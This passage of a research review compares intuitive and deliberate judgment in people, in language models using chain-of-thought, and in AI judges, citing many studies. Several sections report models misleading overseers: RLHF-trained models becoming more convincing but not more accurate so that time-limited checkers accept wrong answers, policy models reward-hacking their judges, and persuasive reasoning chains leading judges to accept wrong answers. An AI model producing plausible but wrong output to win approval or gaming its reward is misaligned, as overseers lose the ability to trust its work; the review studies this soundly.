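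Reflection does not always improve accuracy. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found that neither a short nor a long version of guided reflection improved on first impressions, even though the cases were difficult. The paper suggests that novices may have used analysis even when asked for a first impression, which would make the two conditions nearly the same. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about intuition, but it also means that people told to judge by impression may not do so.

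### Formulas and overall impressions in selection

Employers and universities often have several measures of each applicant, such as test scores and interview ratings. They can combine these with a fixed formula or form an overall impression. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies that compared the two methods. Predictions of job performance correlated .44 with actual performance when made by formula and .28 when made from an overall impression. Impressions were less accurate even when the people forming them knew the job and the organisation well.

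Other fields show a similar pattern. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. Only those eight studies could be evidence of a crossover, in which formulas do better on some tasks and experts do better on others. With 136 studies, some of the eight results could be due to chance, so they would need to be replicated before anyone used them to decide when to rely on experts instead of a formula.

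Much of the advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments, then applied them to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained only the clinician's own policy, and it did better because it applied that policy the same way every time. The highway engineers' formulas succeeded on aesthetics for the same reason.

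Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas have the largest advantage over people when cues are either weak or nearly perfect. People miss some weak cues and use the rest inconsistently, and they have lapses of attention even when cues are nearly perfect. The weak-cue case is a problem for the matching claim. Hammond counted an uncertain relation between cues and answer among the properties that induce intuition, so the claim predicts that intuition should do relatively well there. But personnel selection has this kind of uncertainty, and impressions do badly.

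These comparisons concern how people combine information and do not isolate the effect of thinking harder. Like the jam tasters, a selector can write out reasons and still choose an overall rating by feel. Requiring written reasons is therefore a different intervention from requiring a fixed scoring rule, and the evidence for the scoring rule is much stronger. But a formula needs a reliable criterion, a set of similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and people who assess new AI systems often lack all three.

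### Making people think before they accept AI advice

People who oversee AI usually see its answer before they have formed their own. Kahneman and Klein note that operators tend to become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is called automation bias. An obvious remedy is to make overseers think through the problem before they see the AI's answer.

In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. People were less likely to accept bad suggestions with these three designs than when they saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. However, people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those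 who generally enjoy effortful thinking.

The experiment shows that an interface can interrupt automatic acceptance, at least on one kind of task. But catching more bad advice can lower accuracy if people also reject good advice. Suppose an AI gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything judges 90 of them correctly. Someone who catches half the errors but also rejects a tenth of the correct answers judges only 86 correctly.

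Checking has become harder since then, because developers train language models on human approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted its incorrect answers more often, by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce the cues that hurried checkers rely on. Evans and Stanovich expect intuition to do badly in this kind of hostile environment. Because everyone worked under a time limit, the experiment cannot show how much extra time would have helped.

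The time raters spend on each item can be a misleading guide to whether slower checking is better, as research on chess shows. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional players. In games with long time limits, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with about a two-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move. The pattern remained when they compared moves by the same player in the same game and accounted for the time left and several measures of difficulty.

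Thinking longer probably did not make the moves worse. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players spend more time on positions they find hard, and that the study's measures of difficulty do not fully capture how hard those positions are for them. The grandmasters who played at two speeds made more blunders when they had less time, which supports this explanation. Records from AI raters would have the same problem. If a rater spends ten minutes on an answer and misjudges it, the answer may have been difficult, and a quick verdict might have been wrong too.

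### Whether raters can learn from their mistakes

There is little direct evidence on how deliberation affects people's accuracy when they rate AI output, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest where raters' intuition might be reliable. A programmer who reviews AI-written code and then sees it pass or fail its tests gets quick, clear feedback. Over months, the programmer could learn to sense which code is likely to break. Someone who rates the helpfulness of medical advice rarely learns what happened to the patient.

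Many raters learn only whether they agreed with other raters. This teaches them the majority's taste, including any errors that most raters share. The feedback is also noisy because raters often disagree, and even experts do not always agree on which of two safety proposals is better. A rater who accepts a plausible but false answer may never find out. If colleagues accepted it too, the feedback will reward the mistake, and the rater can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

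What raters learn from practice may also go out of date. A rater might learn that clumsy wording often accompanies factual errors, but the next model might make its errors in fluent prose. The rater could not tell from their own confidence that a once-regular environment had changed.

Organisations could improve the feedback by mixing in items with known answers and telling raters soon afterwards how they did. They would have to score each kind of error separately, because a rater who is good at noticing faulty arithmetic may be poor at noticing an invented source. For items without known answers, the diagnosis studies suggest having raters note a first verdict and then search the answer for evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar exercise for plans, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down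 reasons why.

Researchers could also use items with known answers to properly test the matching claim among raters. They could randomly assign raters to give a quick verdict or work through explicit steps on several kinds of output, then check whether quick verdicts were more accurate for any kind.

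## Tests of step-by-step reasoning in language models

Researchers can compare two modes of judgment more easily in language models than in people. They can give a model thousands of problems twice, once asking it to reason first and once asking only for the answer, and the first run doesn't affect the second. Tests on models from 2024 found that reasoning first helped a model on some tasks and hurt the same model on others. In newer models the harm from reasoning is less consistent, and there is little evidence about the strongest ones.

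### How written reasoning affects the answer

Chain-of-thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model adding up a restaurant bill can write a running total after each dish. Each total becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so it never has to do the whole sum at once.

A model that answers directly draws its answer y from the probabilities p(y | x), where x is the question. A model that reasons first draws a text r from p(r | x) and then draws its answer from p(y | x, r). Because the answer depends on r, correct steps in r can improve it and mistakes can make it worse.

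The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) likens chain-of-thought to explaining one's thoughts aloud, and direct answering to thinking silently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) cites a finding that, across seven reasoning tasks, models write longer reasoning on the problems that take people longer.

Models also differ from people in that their earlier words stay available to them exactly as written, whereas people forget parts of their own reasoning. People give up quickly on some hard problems, while a model may write at length and still get them wrong. A model's written steps may not determine its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that an irrelevant number in the question pulled models' estimates towards it, even when they had reasoned the most.

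### Which human failures should carry over

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to predict where chain-of-thought would make models less accurate. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had reported that people perform worse when they think verbally. They expected chain-of-thought to make a model perform worse only if the model shared the limitation that caused the problem in people.

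They argued that three of the tasks met this condition. Faces and complicated grammars are hard to describe in words, and people who explain things tend to look for broad patterns and neglect exceptions. A model that reasons in human language might have the same problems. In the other three tasks, people had trouble because they lacked training in logic, relied on imagined movement or had limited memory, none of which should affect a model in the same way.

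Three models took all six tests. Each cell gives the result for direct answering, then for chain-of-thought. Results are percentages of correct answers, except for the vehicle task, where they are the average number of passes a model needed to learn a list (lower is better).

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
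| Matching faces | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles with exceptions (passes) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Logical inconsistency (largest set) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Tilting cups | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing an apartment (hardest set) | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

### Three tasks on which reasoning did harm

For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 artificial grammars. The model received 15 legal strings from one grammar and had to determine whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings were legal, and the rest had one wrong letter. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o lost most of its advantage over guessing when it reasoned. Of the eight models tested in both modes, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with reasoning, though the weakest lost only about two points.

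In one failure, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, then rejected a six-letter string for being too short. The string was legal, and nine of the 15 examples had fewer than seven letters. The grammar may have been hard to put into words, but the rule GPT-4o stated was simple and plainly false. Telling GPT-4o to look for common pairs of letters, a sensible strategy for these grammars, raised its accuracy with reasoning only to 68.4%.

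The study's largest accuracy gap, 36.3 points, is between two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons, so Liu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o answering directly. On a subset of 440 problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%. Training may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o's own accuracy fell to 62.5% when it reasoned about what appears to be the same subset, so most of the gap occurs even within one model.

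In the face task, each model was given a picture of a person and had to find that person among five other pictures. All five fitted the same verbal description, including age group, eye colour and hair length. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one of the differences was not significant and two models scored below the guessing rate of 20% in both modes. The models reasoned while making the identification, whereas people in the original experiment did so beforehand, so this version compares the two modes more directly.

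One check counts against the explanation that language is too coarse to tell similar faces apart. If that were the reason, reasoning should have done less harm when the five people had different descriptions, because words would have been more useful. Yet on 100 such problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% when it reasoned step by step. Models may have trouble putting visual information into words in general. For *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to draw fictional people from their names. The models drew features such as hair and eye colour accurately, but did little better than chance when asked to describe those features.

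In the third task, the model learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drove on glaciers or in jungles, predicted the right class for about eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so the model could look up the label it had already seen for that plate. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o kept relying on the feature and got about eight of the ten right, often until it reached the limit of 15 passes.

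On the first pass, though, GPT-4o did better with reasoning. A broad pattern helps with a vehicle the model has never seen, but it helps less once the right label is available. So the better mode changed within a single task as the model received more feedback.

The harm from reasoning also disappeared when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check for a matching licence plate. In all 15 trials, both modes then labelled every vehicle correctly on the second pass. This fits Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's view that accuracy depends on the rule used.

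### Three tasks without the human pattern

In the inconsistency task, the model read two statements and judged whether both could be true. For example, the statements might be "If it is raining, then the street is always wet" and "It is raining, but the street is not wet." People who first explain how both statements could be true become worse at noticing the conflict, but GPT-4o improved by about 41 points with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that models were trained on a great deal of formal logic and can apply it when they write out steps. However, reasoning lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by between four and eight points on the two larger sets of problems, so they may show something like the human pattern.

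In the cup task, the model saw one cup containing water and one empty cup, and picked how full the empty cup would need to be for both to pour at the same angle. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no significant difference to the performance of any of the five models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lack the experience of movement that gives people good intuitions, so reasoning had no good intuition to disrupt. But the test had only 100 problems, too few to rule out that reasoning did moderate harm.

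A newer test with knot diagrams suggests that reasoning cannot make up for what a model fails to see in a picture. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) tested whether models could identify the move that turned one diagram into another. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 88% when the diagrams were given as symbols, but no model scored above 35% when they were given as pictures.

The apartment task comes from Dijksterhuis's work on distraction, in which people have to deliberate from memory. A model can instead consult every statement in its context, the text it can draw on while writing. Liu and colleagues gave the models 320 statements, more than six times as many as in the human experiment, but the models could still consult them all and write down sums as they went. Both Claude models chose better with reasoning. GPT-4o improved only when the best apartment was much better than the others, and Llama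 3.1 70B did much worse because it often reasoned without giving an answer.

This task is a weak test of the shared-limit condition. Later studies of people did not replicate the advantage of distraction, so there may be no human failure for the models to share. The criterion also favoured analysis, because the best apartment was the one with the highest total of feature ratings, and the models reasoned by adding up features.

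Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might also explain why some human failures did not appear. Their method still found harm more efficiently than a random search would. They compared their 50 results with 378 from standard benchmarks, and none of 100,000 random samples of 50 benchmark results had as large an average drop in performance. This is good evidence that psychology helps to find harmful cases, but weaker evidence for the condition itself, which was tested on only six tasks.

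GPT-4o shows a crossover between the grammar and inconsistency tasks. With reasoning, it scored 23 points lower on grammar and 41 points higher on inconsistency. Both tasks have exact right answers and well over a thousand problems, so chance cannot explain the result. This is stronger evidence for a crossover than any of the human experiments provide. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about two points higher with reasoning on both tasks, so the better mode depends on the model as well as the task. Routing grammar problems to direct answering would help GPT-4o but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

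### Where reasoning usually helps

Liu and colleagues chose tasks to find cases where reasoning hurts performance, so their results do not show how often it does so on ordinary tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

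Their own tests of 14 models on 20 data sets had a similar result. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but has overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. On many of the tests, little of the gain came from writing a plan and then answering immediately. Most came from working through the calculation in writing, and results were usually better still when a computer program carried out the plan.

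These averages suggest that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning varies in size, from large on calculation to roughly zero elsewhere. They are compatible with the crossovers in GPT-4o, because gains on some tasks and losses on others can average out to near zero.

### Learning a pattern from examples

Step-by-step reasoning seems to do harm most often when a model has to learn from examples. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine data sets in which the model had to work out a pattern from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought reasoning by an average of 5.1 points.

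Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, which suggests that models use examples less well when more text separates the examples from the answer. Moving the reasoning in front of the examples recovered some of the lost accuracy. Some of the harm that looks like human overthinking may therefore come from putting any text between the examples and the answer.

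The models also often inferred the wrong pattern. On one data set, they answered 16.7% of the problems correctly with chain-of-thought, but in a separate test they both found the pattern and applied it correctly for only 5.3%. They evidently reached some right answers without describing the rule correctly, much as people do with artificial grammars.

### Whether the harm persists in newer models

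Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Liu and colleagues' six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Several related experiments compare reasoning models with different models that answer directly. On three of the pattern-learning data sets, Zheng and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as the 26.5% DeepSeek-V3 averaged when answering directly. Two smaller reasoning models did worse, at 18.7% and 13.5%.

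In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of games with hidden rules, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts diagonally. Models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, found one of these unusual chess rules 55–65% of the time, while reasoning models found it less than 25% of the time. Three of the four reasoning models were small, so size may explain part of the gap, but the fourth, o3, was a leading model at the time.

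Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model are more informative. *SyntaxBench* (2026) does this for tasks involving the letters in strings. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) has models infer features of a language's grammar from examples, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test.

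| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in strings, one example | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Features of a grammar | Qwen3.6 | 63.6% | 62.2% |
| Features of a grammar | Gemma 4 | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Law school admission test | GPT-5 | 95.5% | 98.8% |

The loss on letters shows that reasoning can still hurt a 2026 model's performance, but it does not fit the human pattern well, because tasks such as finding the longest string in a list have simple explicit rules and ought to suit analysis. *SyntaxBench* attributes the loss to less consistent answer formatting when the model reasoned about tasks it could already do. The grammar result compares more reasoning with less, because both models still wrote out steps with the reasoning mode off.

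The admission test results match the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found. With reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 38 questions that it had missed without it, and missed three that it had answered correctly. Claude Opus 4's whole gain came from logical reasoning questions, and its performance on reading comprehension barely changed.

Other studies suggest that the harm depends on the model's strength and the problem's difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) used sentences that mislead readers at first, like "the old man the boat". Reasoning often made models worse at understanding them, but GPT-5 improved greatly when its reasoning effort went from low to high. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what one person believes another person thinks. Long reasoning hurt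 performance on complex problems and made no significant difference on easier ones. Doctors showed nearly the opposite pattern, since reflection helped them most with complex cases.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning disrupts statistical associations in general, which could explain the grammar result. They had models pair words about careers and families with men's or women's names, then scored how closely the pairs followed stereotypes, from −1 to 1. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from .59 to .18. It also lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, but not those of Google's or Meta's.

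If reasoning weakened all such associations, it should also have weakened harmless ones, such as the negative tone that "cause" picks up from phrases like "cause damage". Apsel and Jones found no such reduction. Their test covered associations learned in training, but the grammar task requires a model to learn a pattern from examples it is given, so reasoning might still interfere with that task. Liu and colleagues have released the data for all six tasks, so other researchers could check this on current models.

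## AI judges with and without written reasoning

An AI judge has to pick the better answer, not produce one, so findings about reasoning in problem solving may not apply to judging. Studies that compare judges with and without written reasoning find that reasoning helps a great deal when the judge can check an answer, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in ordinary conversation. The main evidence that reasoning can make a judge worse comes from creative writing, where the studies disagree.

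### The same models in both modes

*Reasoning Is Not Free* compared judging with and without written reasoning in three small open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model chose the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers checked its choices against the labels in three benchmarks. Half of JudgeBench's 620 pairs test college-level knowledge, and the rest cover reasoning, mathematics and coding. Nearly half of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs cover mathematics or coding, and the others cover general chat and safety, such as whether a model should refuse a dangerous request. RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

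Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% in the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% in the middle one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% in the largest. It also used roughly 6 to 19 times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

The gains came mostly in mathematics and coding. Verdicts on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. These losses could indicate a crossover, but on a test as small as JudgeBench's 308 knowledge pairs, a difference of three or four points between the modes could easily be chance.

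The judges with reasoning switched off still wrote a short explanation before the verdict, because their instructions required one. The study therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, and it cannot show how a judge would do if it gave only a verdict.

### Three patterns and a case of each

Written reasoning improved verdicts that depended on checking. In one JudgeBench pair, the task was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of these numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contains a second 7, so the answer is 8. One of the two assistants miscounted the 7s in 49. The judge caught the mistake when it reasoned, but without reasoning it preferred the wrong answer because its explanation was more detailed.

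Written reasoning made no difference when the better answer was obvious. Two assistants explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with and without written reasoning.

Reasoning made judgments worse when it brought in irrelevant considerations. One multiple-choice medical question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. With reasoning off, the judge picked the better of two responses. With reasoning on, it criticized that response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, decided that a different answer option was correct, and picked the other response.

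The tuning-fork case is weaker evidence for intuition than it looks. With reasoning off, the judge again justified its choice partly by the response's greater detail. That preference happened to lead to the right choice here, though it had led to the wrong one in the sevens case. The reasoning judge seems to have failed mainly because it lacked the medical knowledge.

### Why another study favours reasoning more strongly

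*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same family of models. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so that a preference for whichever answer came first could not affect the score. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on RewardBench in English and on a sample from a version in 23 languages (counting two forms of Chinese). These are its accuracies with reasoning off and on:

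| Category | English | 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 93.95% → 93.85% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% → 78.8% | 56.5% → 67.3% |
| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 78.6% → 83.0% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 73.3% → 93.6% |
| Plain average | 79.1% → 89.7% | 75.57% → 84.45% |

The averages give each category equal weight. RewardBench's "Reasoning" category, which consists of mathematics and coding, accounts for more than half of the 8.9-point gain across languages. Scores on ordinary chat did not improve. The two studies therefore agree on which tasks benefit from reasoning, and the second looks more favourable mainly because its headline figure is an average. For a judge whose work was 80% ordinary chat and 20% safety, the same results imply a gain of less than one point.

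The gain on Chat Hard shows that checking matters outside mathematics too. In some of these pairs, the worse answer is eloquent but wrong, or it solves a slightly different problem from the one the user set. Evans and Stanovich would call this a hostile environment. A judge has to compare each answer with the instruction and ignore how good it sounds.

The study also counted the English pairs on which only one of the two modes was right:

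| Category | Only reasoning right | Only non-reasoning right |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Chat Hard | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Reasoning | 16.6% | 1.7% |

Judges did better with written reasoning in every category, though the margin varied. A perfect router, which would choose the better mode for each pair, would gain only about two to four points over always using reasoning. Some of that gain could not be achieved in practice, because the judges' answers are partly random and two runs of the same judge would also disagree on some pairs.

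As in the other study, the judges with reasoning off produced more than a verdict. On ordinary chat, their output took about a quarter as much computation as the reasoning judges' output, far more than a single letter would need. The models in both studies are also small, so the results provide little direct evidence about the much larger models that leading laboratories can use as judges.

Written reasoning does not make a judge reliable if the model is too weak for the task. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety both with and without reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

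### Written criteria and resistance to bias

On safety, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that a rubric, a written list of criteria for the item, helped two models more than reasoning did. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 71.6% to 84.5% with a rubric but only to 71.7% with reasoning. The rubric lowered the smallest model's accuracy.

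The rubrics describe a correct refusal and list the failures to penalise. A judge that follows one is applying explicit criteria that somebody else worked out, so this result doesn't show that intuition works better. The highway engineers had similar help when Hammond's group chose the features of each road for them. On safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy, stating the policy helped these judges more than leaving them to work it out by reasoning. A reasoning judge with the same rubric might do better still.

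Reasoning also made verdicts harder to sway. When the researchers had another model pad out the worse answer, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. When they added a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the figures were 91.8% and 86.6%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, but they support using reasoning wherever people or models try to sway the judge with length or claims of popularity.

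### Stories that readers voted for

Creative writing is a better place to look for an advantage of intuition, because one story can be better than another without being more correct. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained judges to predict which of two stories had received more upvotes on a Reddit forum for stories written from prompts. They used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. To reduce the influence of luck and timing, they required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear gap between the two, and the winner was always the story posted later. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time.

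They trained three kinds of judge from the same families of open models. One gave each story a separate score, r, and training adjusted the scores to fit

probability that readers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Another kind read both stories and answered with a single letter. The remaining kind wrote out its reasoning before the letter.

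The best scoring judge agreed with the readers 78% of the time, and the best single-letter judge did almost as well. Accuracy fell to 72% with written reasoning. A six-point gap on 2,480 pairs is too large to be chance. The comparison is cleaner in one respect than those with the Qwen3 models, because the single-letter judge really is a direct judge.

However, Fein and colleagues trained the judges to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, whose own judgments of the stories matched the readers' only 70% of the time. The trained judges may have picked up some of its mistakes by learning to argue like it. Larger reasoning judges did somewhat better, reaching 74%. Imitating another model's reasoning hurt these judges, but a judge that had learned to reason from its own successes and failures might do better.

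*UniCreative* (2026) suggests as much. Its judge writes criteria for the particular request, then compares the two texts. It agreed with the labels 80.7% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best judges that only give scores and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two comparison figures match those in LitBench, so the test may be the same. If it is, reasoning lowers agreement by six points or raises it by almost three, depending on how the judge learned to reason.

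Fein and colleagues also found that untrained judges' verdicts were more often correct when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. Sieck and colleagues found almost no such link in people comparing stories, although their participants were judging analogies rather than quality.

### Stories that trained annotators scored

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, seem to find the opposite. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres ranging from poems and adventure stories to advertisements and meeting minutes. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, so that judges could not choose the better text by spotting mistakes, and also removed pairs with large differences in length. In the abstract, they report 81.8% accuracy for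 judges that reason and 52.7% for judges that only output a score.

The contrast is misleading, because 81.8% is the best result of one reasoning judge in one language, while 52.7% is the average of four direct judges in two languages. The full results overlap:

| Judge | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
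| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The reasoning judges score about 65% when averaged in the same way as the direct judges. They still lead by 12 points, but the lead comes largely from one model. Two reasoning judges of the same size differ by 25 points in English, so something other than reasoning has a very large effect. One of the direct judges, AceMath, was built for mathematics, so there was no particular reason to expect it to judge poems well. The last two judges also have identical English results in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

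Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models, which averaged 53.9%, and found no link between reasoning ability and accuracy. Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0% in English, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, scored 68.7%. But the study's "standard" group included DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which also reason before answering, and all the models had to justify their choice, so these results cannot isolate the effect of reasoning either.

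Scores varied widely between genres, but some genres had very few pairs. In Chinese poetry, one judge scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, consistent with 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. Differences like these are not a sound basis for deciding which genres need reasoning.

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. LitBench is the better evidence about mode because only it compares the modes within the same model families and with the same training pairs. Its results favour the direct judge. WritingPreferenceBench shows that one particular reasoning judge predicts the preferences of the benchmark's annotators well.

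### Judges that train other models

Providing training rewards is a harder test for a judge than a benchmark, because the model in training may learn to earn high scores without doing good work, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and direct judges in this role on open-ended tasks. In one experiment, the judges were based on Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the independent standard.

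All the models in training eventually earned very high scores from their own judges, and those with direct judges did so faster. But the larger model's scores for the models trained with direct judges fell to a very low level, even as the rewards from their own judges kept rising. Its scores for the models trained with reasoning judges also fell, but less severely and from a higher peak.

The experiment suggests that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit on tasks without a checkable answer, where an ordinary accuracy test might show little difference. Reasoning does not make the judge safe to optimise against indefinitely. The use of gpt-oss-120b as the standard is also open to question, because it is a reasoning model and may share some of the reasoning judges' preferences. Human ratings of the finished models would be a more independent check.

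### Choosing between safety proposals

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so judging research ideas may become an important part of AI oversight. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a November 2026 rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

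A score of 60% means about 55 correct choices, while guessing would give 46 on average. A single guesser would do this well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. So even the best result is only modest evidence that a model could tell good proposals from bad ones. The low scores in the rerun suggest that models have not gained this ability through general progress in AI.

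These scores don't isolate the effect of either mode, because none of them compares a model's reasoned verdicts with the same model's direct verdicts. The models might lack the relevant knowledge, or they might have it but abandon a sound initial judgment while reasoning. Running each model in both modes on the same 92 pairs would be a start, but with so few pairs, only a difference of ten points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

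### Showing a judge the answerer's reasoning

A judge can also read reasoning that it didn't write. Many systems reason before they answer, and a developer can pass that reasoning to the judge along with the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested the effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. In one condition, the judge saw only the question and the answer, and in the other it also saw the reasoning that had led to the answer. In both, the judge said only whether it was certain that the answer was correct.

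The table shows how often the verdict was right, first without the answerer's reasoning and then with it. Natural Questions is a set of short factual questions. The mathematics set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Judge | Natural Questions, answers by Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mathematics, answers by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% | 67.9% → 57.9% |
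| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 88.0% → 51.6% | 95.7% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 58.6% → 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 90.0% → 55.8% | 63.6% → 62.1% |

Reasoning from a weak answerer misled the weak judge but helped two of the three strong judges on factual questions. Reasoning from a strong answerer misled all the judges. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and about 87% with it.

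For example, when asked about a woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B began by placing the song on the wrong album. The rest of its reasoning was consistent and plausible, but it ended with the wrong name. A judge that lacks the correct answer can detect only that the reasoning is coherent.

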